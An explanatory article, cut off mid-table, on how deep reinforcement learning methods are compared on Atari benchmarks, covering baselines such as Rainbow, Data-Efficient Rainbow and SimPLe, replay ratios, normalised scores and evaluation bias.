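# How to Compare Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods Fairly

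## What is being compared when one deep reinforcement learning method is said to beat another?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, uses a many-layered neural network to choose actions and learns by trial and error which ones earn reward. Researchers test these agents mostly on video games and simulated robots. A paper that proposes a new method usually compares its scores on a standard set of tasks with those of an existing method, called the baseline, and infers from higher scores that the new idea works. The baseline serves as the experimental control, like the untreated group in a drug trial. The inference is sound only if the two methods are alike in everything else that affects the score, and often they are not.

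The problem is well documented in pixel-based reinforcement learning, where the agent sees raw images instead of exact state values such as positions and speeds. Much of the evidence comes from Atari 2600 video games.

### How an agent learns from the screen

At each step of training, the agent receives an image from the game and picks an action, and the game returns a reward (in Atari, the change in the score) and the next image. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Working out which action earned a reward is hard because the reward may arrive thousands of steps later.

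Most of the agents discussed here use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in situation s. When it takes that action, receives reward r and lands in situation s′, it moves the estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one, so it learns about actions it would otherwise ignore.

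Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table of estimates with an image-processing neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), and trained it on seven Atari games with the same settings for each. DQN stores up to a million recent transitions (image, action, reward, next image) in a replay buffer and learns from small batches drawn from it at random. Learning from consecutive images in order is inefficient because they resemble one another, and the agent's current behaviour determines what data it sees next, which can create harmful feedback loops. Random sampling from a long history reduces both problems and lets the agent learn from each transition many times. The 2015 version of DQN also has a target network, a copy of the main network that computes the targets and is updated only at intervals. Without it, the targets would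 shift with every correction to the estimates.

Researchers then published many improvements to DQN, and Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them in one agent:

- Double Q-learning chooses the best next action with one network and values it with the other, which reduces a tendency to overestimate.
- Prioritised replay draws more often the transitions on which the agent's prediction was furthest off.
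- Dueling networks estimate separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds to it.
- Multi-step learning adds up the rewards of several steps (three in Rainbow) before it falls back on an estimate, so news of a reward reaches earlier decisions sooner.
- Distributional learning predicts the whole spread of possible returns and not just their average.
- Noisy networks explore by means of random noise inside the network, which the agent can learn to ignore, and so do away with random actions.

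Rainbow's median score on 57 Atari games was 223% of the human reference, compared with 79% for DQN. Rainbow became the usual baseline for later work on Atari.

### Frames, interactions and updates

A frame is one of the 60 video images the console produces each second. An interaction is one action chosen by the agent, and on Atari it usually lasts four frames because the agent repeats the action. An update is one gradient step, a small change to the network's weights computed from one batch of stored experience (32 transitions in DQN and Rainbow). The replay ratio is the number of updates per interaction. Some papers call it the update-to-data ratio, including *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which lists a ratio of 1/4 for DQN on Atari.

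Canonical Rainbow makes one update every four interactions, so its replay ratio is also 1/4. The standard Atari experiment and the low-data version, Atari 100k, then compare as follows:

| | Standard Atari | Atari 100k |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 200,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Interactions (frames ÷ 4) | 50,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Updates at a replay ratio of 1/4 | 12,500,000 | 25,000 |
| Playing time at 60 frames a second | about 38 days | just under 2 hours |

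The word "step" can mean either a frame or an interaction, so a careless reader can be wrong by a factor of four. *NASDAQ* (2026), which presents a recent agent, states that its 100,000 time steps are 400,000 steps of the original game. The bottom rows of the table also matter. Canonical Rainbow waits for 20,000 interactions before it starts to learn, which leaves it about 20,000 updates in the low-data setting, compared with more than twelve million in the full schedule. Those settings suit the full schedule, and *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) changed them for 100,000 interactions, producing the agent now known as Data-Efficient Rainbow.

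A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training, such as the replay ratio or the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. A run is one complete training of one method on one task from a fresh start. A seed is the number that initialises a program's random number generators. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that graphics processors and machine-learning software add randomness that a fixed seed may not control, so two runs with the same seed can differ.

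### The benchmarks and their scores

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Atari 100k benchmark to measure how well an agent could play after about as much practice as a person might get in an afternoon. It has 26 games, chosen from those that do not demand elaborate exploration. Aggregate scores have passed the human reference, and researchers still use the benchmark in late 2026.

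The other recurring benchmark in this literature is the DeepMind Control Suite, which *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced as a standard set of physical control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated figure walk. Its actions are continuous forces, whereas Atari's are joystick positions. An agent can receive either the exact state or an image. For the pole-balancing task in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019), the state is five numbers, while the image is 84 × 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers. *V-Simba* (2026) still treats the suite as a standard benchmark but drops its easy tasks because they no longer pose much difficulty.

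Almost every task in the Control Suite pays a reward between 0 and 1 at each step of a 1,000-step episode, so returns run from 0 to 1,000 and, as *dm_control* (2020) notes, are easy to average over tasks. Atari games have no common scale. Researchers therefore convert each score into a human-normalised score:

(agent score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

The normalised score sets random play to 0 and the human reference to 1. On the game Alien, van Hasselt and colleagues report 227.8 for random play, 7127.7 for the human and 739.9 for their agent after two hours of play. The agent is 512.1 points above random play and the human is 6899.9 points above it, so the agent's normalised score is 512.1 ÷ 6899.9, or about 0.074. This means it has covered about 7% of the distance from random to human play. The 2026 agent in *NASDAQ* averages 1183 on the same game, a normalised score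 of still only about 0.14.

The reference values are constants. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses the same two numbers for Alien and traces them to the DQN work at DeepMind, where the "human" was a professional game tester. These constants make scores comparable between papers, but they also weight the games very unequally. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 and the human 12.1, so one point adds 0.083 to the normalized score, more than the agent's entire normalized score on Alien. A few such games can dominate an average over 26, so many recent papers report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all run scores.

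### What else can produce a higher score

If two agents play the same 26 games for 100,000 interactions each and one has the higher average score, the new idea behind that agent is only one possible explanation.

The interaction budget doesn't limit the number of updates. An agent may make one update per interaction or eight and still report 100,000 interactions. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, ran all their agents at the same replay ratio, two updates per interaction. They were testing an ensemble of five networks that average their estimates, built on BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a strong agent from 2023. Because five networks have five times the parameters of one, they controlled for size by also testing a single BBF network widened from about 39 million parameters to about 210 million. The widened network scored 0.72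 (interquartile mean), against 0.84 for ordinary BBF and 0.96 for the ensemble. A larger network can evidently lower the score as well as raise it, so when a new method comes with its own network, nobody knows in advance whether that network will help or hurt.

Methods also differ in their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. DQN used RMSProp, while Rainbow uses Adam with a learning rate a quarter of DQN's. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, cites a 2021 study he did with Johan Obando-Ceron, in which simply switching DQN to Adam improved it significantly. Some of Rainbow's improvement over the original DQN may therefore come from the change of optimiser rather than from its six additions.

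The comparison also includes the settings that connect the game to the network. The standard recipe turns each image grey, shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels, stacks the last four images, repeats each action for four frames and clips every reward to between −1 and 1. Castro varied the action repeat and the number of stacked images for DQN on five games and found that both had large effects. Whether an episode ends when the player loses a life also had a large effect. Two widely used software libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium, leave that option off by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 turn it on. A researcher can therefore copy every hyperparameter of a baseline into another library and still train it on a different version of the game.

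Even when training is identical, the scoring rule can change the result of a comparison. Hessel and colleagues tested trained agents in two ways: from the normal start of the game after a random number of idle actions, and from positions taken from human play. Rainbow's median score fell from 223% in the first test to 153% in the second. Two baselines also changed order, as a DQN variant with dueling networks led one with prioritised replay by 151% to 140% from normal starts but trailed it by 117% to 128% from human positions. Results can also depend on which part of training is scored. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the agent Wayfarer compares better with DreamerV3 when scores are averaged over all of training than when they are averaged over the last tenth, the rule used for the paper's main results. Both rules are legitimate, but averaging over all of training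 rewards fast learning, while averaging over the last tenth rewards the level an agent finally reaches.

Tuning is harder to see in a published table. Hessel and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. They started from the values in the original papers, adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand, and compared three learning rates, three lengths of multi-step return and three strengths of prioritisation. Five of the seven baselines in their summary table have scores from earlier publications, with whatever tuning the earlier researchers had done. Nothing suggests that this explains a lead as wide as Rainbow's, but it could explain a lead of a few per cent. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings and runs that researchers spend on it before they report its final score, and few papers state one for the baseline.

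The remaining source of difference is chance. Two runs of the same agent start from different random weights, explore differently and so collect different experience. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained identically configured agents 100 times per task. On one Control Suite task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs of PPO, a popular algorithm that has no replay buffer, failed. They also trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games, for 50 million steps. Scaled from 0 to 100 over each game's score range and averaged over the games, DQN's 95th-percentile score was 28 and Rainbow's 5th-percentile score was 49. Chance cannot explain that gap, but the gaps claimed for most new methods are far smaller, and Agarwal and colleagues report that 3 to 10 runs per task are the norm.

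### Ranking recipes and attributing a gain

How much these differences matter depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who needs an agent for a task wants to know which recipe scores higher, where a recipe is the whole package of algorithm, network, optimiser, replay ratio and settings. Differences in the network or replay ratio are legitimate here because they are part of the recipe. A fair ranking requires the same game settings, number of interactions and scoring rule for every recipe, enough runs, and a similar tuning budget for finding each recipe's best settings.

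Someone who wants to build on an idea needs to know which component caused the gain, and a ranking is nearly useless for that. They need a controlled comparison, in which the methods differ only in the component being tested. Researchers typically take one agent in one code base and either add the component or remove it, which is called an ablation when they remove it.

*Rainbow* both ranks whole agents, with a median score of 223% for Rainbow against 79% for DQN, and tests how much each component contributes. For the second purpose, Hessel and colleagues removed the six components one at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning did the most damage, and the full agent beat each of those two ablations in 53 of the 57 games. Removing dueling networks made no significant difference in aggregate, and removing double Q-learning made little difference, even though DQN with double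 Q-learning had a published median of 117%, well above plain DQN. They hypothesise that Rainbow's distributional component, which confines predicted returns to a range from −10 to 10, already limits the overestimation that double Q-learning corrects. If so, an ablation measures what a component adds to one particular agent, and the same component may contribute more or less in another.

Castro argues that the field has put too much effort into ranking methods. He points out that researchers want techniques that transfer to problems that matter, not a superhuman Atari player, and that a higher aggregate score gives little reason to expect such transfer.

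A single experiment can be good evidence about what caused an improvement but weak evidence about which method is better. The ensemble scored 0.96 to BBF's 0.84 with the same replay ratio and almost the same hyperparameters, and the widened network rules out size alone as the explanation. This is good evidence that the changes to BBF caused the gain, but the ensemble version also drops double Q-learning and the target network, so the credit goes to the changes as a group. It is much weaker evidence that the ensemble is the better method, because BBF does best at a replay ratio of 8 and Feigenbaum and colleagues ran it at 2 to save computing. They expect their ensemble to gain from more updates too, which is plausible but untested. The ensemble also used about eight times as much computing time as BBF. Running BBF at a replay ratio of 8, with four times the updates, would probably have used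 less computing time than the ensemble did.

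## Did learned world models beat Rainbow on Atari, or was Rainbow held back?

In 2019 Kaiser and colleagues reported that an agent that learns to predict each game's video outscored Rainbow after 100,000 interactions. Most of that lead came from Rainbow's settings. Within about a year, two re-examinations found that Rainbow with a few changed settings caught up with the new agent while using far less computing.

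The new agent, SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), is model-based. It learns a world model, a network that takes recent images and an action and predicts the next image and reward. Rainbow is model-free because it learns only how valuable each action is. A world model is appealing because the agent can practise inside it without using any real interactions.

### How SimPLe reached its result

In each round of SimPLe, the agent plays the real game for 6,400 interactions, the world model trains on the recorded images, and the agent then practises inside the model for at least 800,000 simulated steps. These practice games are short and start from recorded images, because small errors in one predicted image carry over into the next. The agent learns inside the model with PPO rather than Q-learning. Over 16 rounds it uses 102,400 real interactions and about 15.2 million simulated ones, nearly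 150 for every real one.

According to Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with a version of Rainbow that they had tuned for learning from little data, but they did not disclose its settings. SimPLe scored higher on 20 of the 26 games. Its median human-normalised score was about 10%, against about 2% for the tuned Rainbow. The most striking result was on Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point only on reaching the far side. SimPLe scored 16.7 and the tuned Rainbow scored 0.1.

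The two agents also differed greatly in how much they trained on the same amount of play, so these numbers may be weaker evidence than they seem that a learned model is the way to make an agent data-efficient.

### Why the comparison was lopsided

In 100,000 interactions, canonical Rainbow makes about 20,000 updates, each on 32 stored transitions, so it learns from a total of about 640,000 replayed transitions. SimPLe's policy learned from 15.2 million simulated transitions, about 24 times as many.

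Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that a replay buffer can also provide the extra practice that a world model is meant to provide. They define planning as any use of additional computation, without additional data, to improve an agent's predictions or behaviour. By that definition, repeatedly drawing the same stored transitions is planning, and an agent can do as much of it as its designer allows.

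They also argue that if a world model perfectly reproduced every transition the agent had seen, and the agent used it only to generate transitions from situations it had already visited, the updates would be identical to those from replay. Learned models make mistakes, so an agent that uses one only in this way should do no better than with replay. In a small maze, they found that Q-learning improved at a similar rate with replay and with a learned model as the number of updates per interaction rose.

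The equivalence is limited because a model can predict what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action, which a replay buffer cannot do. SimPLe also runs its model for many steps in a row, so it reaches situations the agent never recorded. The argument gives good reason to expect replay to be competitive, but it does not prove that SimPLe's model was useless.

van Hasselt and colleagues also identify a way in which a model can do harm. Suppose the agent draws a stored situation A, and the model predicts that it leads to B, which the agent has never stored. Q-learning moves the value of A towards a target that includes the estimated value of B. The agent never corrects the value of B directly, because B is not in the buffer, but that value still shifts whenever the network's weights change. If B's estimate tends to rise when A's does, the two can push each other up without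 limit. For value estimates that are linear in the features of a situation, they prove that learning from whole episodes replayed uniformly is stable, while a similar algorithm that uses a learned model can diverge. They add that it need not diverge in practice, and SimPLe was evidently stable enough to learn.

They do see good uses for models. In a maze of four rooms, an agent that used its model to look several steps ahead before choosing each action finished its episodes in fewer steps. Agents also learned faster when the model predicted which earlier situations could have led to a stored one than when it predicted forwards from it. They suggest that an inaccurate backward model does less damage because it updates the values of imaginary situations rather than real ones. SimPLe instead trained its policy on forward play simulated by its model, the use they expected to help least.

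### How van Hasselt and colleagues changed Rainbow

To test the argument, van Hasselt and colleagues trained Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER) on the same 26 games for 100,000 interactions. DER uses the same algorithm as Rainbow but changes the settings listed in the table.

| Setting | Canonical Rainbow | Data-Efficient Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions per update | 4 | 1 |
| Length of multi-step return | 3 | 20 |
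| Interactions before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Replay buffer | 1,000,000 transitions | unlimited |
| Channels in the convolutional layers | 32, 64, 64 | 32, 64 |
| Filter sizes | 8 × 8, 4 × 4, 3 × 3 | 5 × 5, 5 × 5 |
| Units in the hidden layer | 512 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 |

The first change raises the replay ratio from 1/4 to 1. Together with the earlier start, this gives DER 98,400 updates, almost five times as many as canonical Rainbow would make. DER still replays only about 3.2 million transitions, roughly a fifth of the number SimPLe drew from its model, and reading a transition from memory takes much less compute than generating one with a large network.

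The earlier start matters because canonical Rainbow doesn't train its network during the first 20,000 interactions, which are a negligible part of a run of 50 million but a fifth of a run of 100,000. The larger buffer makes no difference here, since the old one could already hold all 100,000 transitions.

The multi-step return needs more explanation. For a return of length n, the target for an action is

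target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (estimated value of the situation n steps later)

A longer return relies more on rewards the agent has received and less on the network's own estimates, which are poor early in training. How quickly information about a reward reaches earlier decisions also depends on the target network, which supplies the estimate at the end of the formula and which the agent refreshes every 2,000 updates. If the network did not generalise from one image to another, this information could travel back by only one return length per refresh. Canonical Rainbow would refresh the target network 10 times in 100,000 interactions, so a reward could affect decisions up to about 33 interactions before it, or roughly two seconds of play. DER refreshes it 49 times and uses 20-step returns, so a reward could affect decisions up to about 1,000 interactions before it, or more than a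 minute of play. Networks do generalise, so the real figures will differ, but the gap is so wide that the two agents clearly face different learning problems. A drawback of long returns is that they include actions the agent took under an older policy and might no longer choose.

DER's network is also smaller. With no padding at the image edges, its convolutional layers pass 576 numbers to the rest of the network, compared with 3,136 in canonical Rainbow. In their main text, van Hasselt and colleagues describe the network as fairly standard. They give the learning rate only in the full list of settings in the appendix.

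### What DER scored

With the canonical settings, Rainbow did poorly over 100,000 interactions. DER matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 interactions and, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, finished roughly 25% above it. The lead is wider in the final per-game scores in their appendix, where the medians are about 16% for DER and 10% for SimPLe. The DER scores are averages over five runs per game.

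They also report that DER beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games, but the scores in their table give 16. Neither count is decisive. A fair coin tossed 26 times gives 16 or more heads about one time in six.

The ablations are more informative because each changes one thing within the same agent:

- **Return length.** With returns of 5 steps the agent did much worse than with 20, though still about as well as SimPLe. Returns of 10 and 20 steps gave results that a significance test on the five runs could not tell apart.
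- **Update frequency.** One update every four interactions, with returns still 20 steps long, did much worse than one update per interaction. This gap was larger than the gap between the different return lengths.
- **Batch size.** One update every four interactions on 128 transitions replays as much data as one update per interaction on 32, but it scored significantly lower.

Comparing SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated transitions with DER's 3.2 million replayed ones gives a sense of how much training each agent does, but the batch-size result shows that learning also depends on the number of separate updates. By the rough calculation above, 5-step returns with frequent updates and 20-step returns with infrequent updates would both carry a reward back about 250 interactions. The infrequent updates did more harm, so frequent updating must help in some way besides spreading rewards faster. The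 network probably needs many gradient steps just to learn to recognise what is on the screen.

van Hasselt and colleagues did not test the smaller network, the higher learning rate or the earlier start separately. Their ablations therefore identify two changes that mattered, without accounting for all of DER's gain.

### Kielak's simpler change

Kielak reached a similar conclusion by another route. He argued that the new methods of the time owed their data efficiency mainly to a higher replay ratio. SimPLe performs 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real interactions, so he calculated

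(800,000 + 6,400) ÷ 6,400 = 126 steps of experience per real interaction

An agent that updates once every four steps, as DQN does, would then make 126 ÷ 4 = 31.5 updates per real interaction, compared with 0.25 for standard DQN. SimPLe uses PPO, which does not update on DQN's schedule, so 31.5 is not a count of its actual updates. It is still a fair indication of how much more training SimPLe had.

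He then raised Rainbow's replay ratio in an agent called Overtrained Rainbow (OTRainbow), which makes eight updates after every interaction. The name refers to the extra updates, not to overfitting. He also refreshed the target network more often and gradually reduced the agent's random actions over a shorter period. He kept Rainbow's three-step return, larger network and learning rate, and he still waited for 20,000 interactions before the first update. OTRainbow therefore makes about 640,000 updates, more than six times as many as DER.

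OTRainbow beat the tuned Rainbow from the SimPLe paper on all 26 games, which means that baseline was weak despite its tuning. Against SimPLe, OTRainbow won 13 games and lost 13, but its median human-normalised score was 20% to SimPLe's 10%. On Freeway, the game where the world model had seemed to help most, OTRainbow scored 25 to SimPLe's 16.7. Standard Rainbow also learns Freeway with more data. In Kielak's results it scores 0 after 100,000 interactions, 8.2 after 500,000 and 27.5 after a million.

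SimPLe took more than three weeks to train on 100,000 interactions, while OTRainbow finished within a day on eight processor cores. Most of SimPLe's extra computation goes into training the world model and generating images with it, which a replay-based agent doesn't do.

DER has long returns, a small network and a moderate number of updates, while OTRainbow has short returns, a large network and a great many updates. OTRainbow also builds on the Dopamine library's version of Rainbow, which leaves out three of the six original components (double Q-learning, dueling and noisy networks). Both repairs closed the gap despite these differences, which makes it less likely that either was a fluke. Ranking the two agents takes more runs than these two papers provide, and Agarwal and colleagues later ran both 100 times per game.

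### The same test on Episodic Backward Update

Like the world models, Episodic Backward Update (EBU), a model-free change to DQN that Lee, Choi and Chung published in 2019, had a higher replay ratio than its baselines. EBU samples a whole episode instead of random transitions and updates values from the last step to the first, so a reward at the end can affect value estimates at the beginning in a single pass.

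Lee and colleagues trained their agents for 2.5 million interactions, 25 times the Atari 100k budget. EBU makes one update per interaction, while standard DQN makes one every four, and each EBU update covers a whole episode. Kielak therefore trained a DQN with one update per interaction, which he called OTDQN, on 25 games chosen at random from the 49 that Lee and colleagues had used. EBU had beaten standard DQN on 20 of these games, but it beat OTDQN on only 14.

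If two methods are equally good, a given one will win at least 14 of 25 games about a third of the time and at least 20 about one time in 500. A simple change to the baseline thus turned a clear win into something close to a tie, even though OTDQN still learned from far fewer transitions per interaction than EBU.

The results are more mixed for individual games. Lee and colleagues identified Atlantis, Breakout and Video Pinball as games where EBU's gains were large enough to offset its losses elsewhere. OTDQN beat EBU on Atlantis (232,010 to 87,944) and Video Pinball (120,703 to 78,405), but EBU scored about twice as much on Breakout (265.6 to 131.2). Despite its extra updates, OTDQN scored below standard DQN on 9 of the 25 games, including Assault, where it scored 946 to DQN's 2,427. EBU's scores come from the paper by Lee and colleagues and OTDQN's from new runs in other software, so differences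 in code may explain some of the gaps between them. EBU may also have a real advantage on some games that a count of wins doesn't show.

### How far the correction goes

Both corrected Rainbows had settings chosen for 100,000 interactions. This is fair if the aim is to rank agents on Atari 100k, since Kaiser and colleagues designed SimPLe for the same budget. But it means canonical Rainbow's poor results there are weak evidence about the algorithm itself.

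Kielak chose eight updates per interaction because it gave the best results. If he judged this on the same games and runs that he then reported, OTRainbow's scores are somewhat inflated, since the best of several noisy results is usually partly lucky. OTRainbow beat the original tuned Rainbow on every game, so this doesn't matter much for that comparison. The 13–13 tie with SimPLe could change more easily because some games were close. OTRainbow won Battle Zone by 4,060.6 to 4,031.2, and SimPLe won Frostbite by 236.9 to 231.6.

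Both corrections matched the amount of data but not the computation. SimPLe used far more computation, so this imbalance favours SimPLe rather than Rainbow.

The choice of average matters more. The table below shows median and mean human-normalised scores, as percentages, calculated from the per-game scores in the two papers. SimPLe's figure comes first in each cell.

| SimPLe compared with | Games won | Median | Mean |
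|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Rainbow from the SimPLe paper | 20 to 6 | 10% to 2% | 37% to 11% |
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 10 to 16 | 10% to 16% | 36% to 29% |
| OTRainbow | 13 to 13 | 10% to 20% | 37% to 29% |

The papers use slightly different reference scores for humans and random play, and their SimPLe scores come from different versions of the SimPLe paper, so only figures within a row are strictly comparable. SimPLe trails both corrected Rainbows on the median but leads both on the mean because it does very well on a few games, such as Crazy Climber and Boxing. On Pong, it scores 12.8, while OTRainbow scores 1.3 and DER scores −19.3, barely better than random play. SimPLe's strength on these games is probably real, and neither corrected baseline reproduces it. The corrected results support the view that Rainbow performs about as well as SimPLe overall with a small fraction of the computation,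 but not the stronger view that a world model adds nothing.

In the published version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that others had since tuned Rainbow to do better with little data. They report that each of the two corrected agents ties with SimPLe, at 13 games apiece. Their count for DER differs from that of van Hasselt and colleagues because SimPLe's scores had improved since the first preprint. DER's scores do split the games 13 to 13 with the later SimPLe scores that Kielak lists.

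Kielak concludes that the new methods improved performance only because they made more updates, but his experiments show only that more updates are enough for Rainbow to reach a similar level. To show that updates fully explain SimPLe's performance, he would have to vary their number within SimPLe, or replace its world model with a replay buffer and change nothing else. SimPLe and Rainbow also use different learning algorithms, so even a clear win by either would not have isolated the effect of the world model.

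A 2018 experiment by Holland, Talvitie and Bowling comes closer to a controlled comparison. They trained a DQN-style agent on 100 simulated steps for every real one, and also tested a DQN that made extra updates from real data. According to Kielak, the agent with the learned model did no better than the DQN with extra updates. So there was evidence of a problem with this baseline before SimPLe appeared.

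### How DER became an easy target

DER began as a correction to a weak baseline and was not meant to be the best possible Rainbow. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that they had not tried to tune it exhaustively and did not doubt that someone could make it more data-efficient. They wanted "a clean comparison" with SimPLe, so they left many of canonical Rainbow's settings unchanged, although they thought some of these might have large effects. That was sensible for their purpose, because if DER could match SimPLe without exhaustive tuning, a better-tuned Rainbow presumably could too.

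The same choice becomes a problem when DER is the baseline for a later method, because any room left to improve DER's settings then favours the new method. In the comparison with SimPLe, any such room for improvement counted against the DER paper's own conclusion.

Cagatan and Akgun (2023), in *BarlowRL*, provide an example. Their agent starts from DER and adds an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective alongside the reward. Each update takes two randomly cropped versions of the same stack of images and passes both through the network. The loss then pushes each feature to agree between the two versions, while pushing different features to be uncorrelated. For the correlations C between the features of the two versions, the loss is

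Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

where λ sets how strongly the second part counts. The idea is that the network should learn to describe the screen in a useful way even when rewards are rare.

BarlowRL uses nearly all of DER's settings: one update per interaction, 20-step returns, learning that starts at the 1,600th interaction, the small network and a learning rate of 0.0001. Cagatan and Akgun took DER's scores from the 2023 paper that introduced BBF rather than running it themselves. BarlowRL's interquartile mean was 0.278 over 50 runs per game, against 0.183 for DER, and it won 18 of the 26 games. But on Road Runner it scored 2,955 to DER's 11,843.

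The gain is large enough to take seriously, but it has three possible explanations. The new loss may help. Random cropping, which DER doesn't use, may help on its own by giving the network more varied images to learn from. The added objective may also partly make up for poor choices among DER's settings, in which case a better-tuned DER would gain less from it. Because the agents share settings, BarlowRL didn't get a better learning rate or more updates than its baseline, but the comparison doesn't show how either agent would do at its own best settings. Cagatan and Akgun describe DER as having improved on earlier agents purely by adjusting hyperparameters, which is a good reason to suspect that more tuning could improve it again.

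*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) provides evidence of how much room for improvement inherited Rainbow settings can leave. Schmidt and Schmied revised canonical Rainbow for runs of 10 million frames, or 2.5 million interactions, mainly with techniques that others had already published. They did not use DER as a baseline. They used a larger and deeper image network, raised the batch size from 32 to 256 transitions and quadrupled the learning rate. They also constrained the network's layers with spectral normalisation, which stabilises training, and removed Rainbow's distributional component, which made no significant difference over runs of this length.

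Their agent reached a median human-normalised score of 206% across 53 games. Classic Rainbow reached about 70% with the same amount of data, which they estimated from its published learning curves, and 231% with 20 times as much. These scores come from three runs per game and use the best snapshot of the agent saved during training, which favours lucky results. Doubling the number of snapshots raised the apparent performance by about 10%, far too little to explain the difference between 70% and 206%.

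DER keeps Rainbow's batch size of 32, makes the network smaller and multiplies the learning rate by only 1.6. Schmidt and Schmied found large gains with a batch eight times as large, a larger network and a much bigger increase in the learning rate. They also made fewer updates than canonical Rainbow, two for every 64 interactions, but with the larger batch the agent still drew each stored transition eight times on average, as in canonical Rainbow. Replay ratio was therefore not the only setting that had held Rainbow back.

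None of this shows that the same values would improve DER. With 25 times less data, a large network may do worse, and van Hasselt and colleagues found that larger, less frequent batches hurt their agent at 100,000 interactions. But they kept the learning rate fixed, and larger batches often work best with higher learning rates. To separate a new method's contribution from what DER would gain from better tuning, researchers would need to search over learning rate, batch size, network size and replay ratio at 100,000 interactions, with as many trials for DER as for the new method.

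## Why rerun a baseline instead of copying its published score?

Many researchers copy a baseline's scores from an earlier paper instead of running it themselves, as Cagatan and Akgun did with DER. Copying saves a lot of computing, and the scores come from people who knew the method well and wanted it to succeed. But a published score is specific to one code base, one version of one paper and one evaluation protocol (the rules that turn a training run into a reported score). If the new method differs from the baseline in any of these, the difference becomes part of the apparent gain.

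### SimPLe's two scores on Alien

Van Hasselt and colleagues list a score of 405.2 for SimPLe on the game Alien, and Kielak lists 616.9. Both copied their scores correctly from Kaiser and colleagues instead of running SimPLe themselves.

The latest version of the SimPLe paper lists both scores in one table. The lower score comes from the standard configuration, and the higher one comes from a configuration in which Kaiser and colleagues trained the world model five times longer. Van Hasselt and colleagues worked from the first preprint, before Kaiser and colleagues made the longer-trained version their main result.

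Longer training raised the average score on 14 of the 26 games and lowered it on 12. On Kangaroo the score fell from 323.1 to 51.2. Each average covers only five runs. On Alien the standard deviations across runs were 131 for the standard version and 252 for the longer one, so chance may explain part of the 212-point gap. The choice of column still matters, because DER leads SimPLe on games won in one column and only ties with it in the other.

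The human and random reference scores differ too. On Alien, van Hasselt and colleagues use 7127.7 for human play and 227.8 for random play, while Kielak uses 6875 and 184.8. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, SimPLe scores 2.6% in van Hasselt and colleagues' paper and 6.5% in Kielak's. Kielak credits his human scores to the 2015 DQN paper, but *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* cites the same paper for 7127.7, so at least one attribution must be wrong.

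The references differ little on Alien but a lot on Boxing, where Kielak's human score is 4.3 and van Hasselt's is 12.1. SimPLe's later Boxing score of 7.8 is therefore 188% of human level by Kielak's references and 64% by van Hasselt's. This difference alone changes SimPLe's mean over 26 games by almost 5 percentage points. A researcher who copies normalised scores also copies the references used to compute them, so it is safer to copy raw scores and normalise every method with the same constants.

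### CURL and the best of ten evaluations

The mismatch is more serious when two papers score their agents by different rules. CURL, which Laskin, Srinivas and Abbeel published in 2020, adds an image-learning objective to Rainbow. They reported a higher median score on Atari 100k than DER's. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, CURL's score was the highest of ten evaluations made during training, whereas van Hasselt and colleagues had scored DER once, at the end of training.

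Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule and got results far above those reported for CURL. They also ran CURL's released code and scored it like the other agents, by averaging 100 test episodes per run after training. Under this common rule, DER was better than CURL. The choice of rule had affected the scores more than the choice of agent, and comparing scores from different rules had made CURL look better than DER.

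The reason is that the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be one in which the noise was favourable. Suppose an agent's true score is μ and each evaluation adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the agent is equally good at all n evaluations, then

expected maximum = μ + cₙ × σ

where cₙ is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. All n draws fall below a value z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the probability that one draw does. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging z over that density gives

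cₙ = ∫ z × n × φ(z) × Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the normal density. For ten evaluations c₁₀ is about 1.54. The table shows the effect on an agent with a true human-normalised score of 0.15 and noise of 0.05.

| Evaluations | Bias in standard deviations | Expected reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.178 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.208 |
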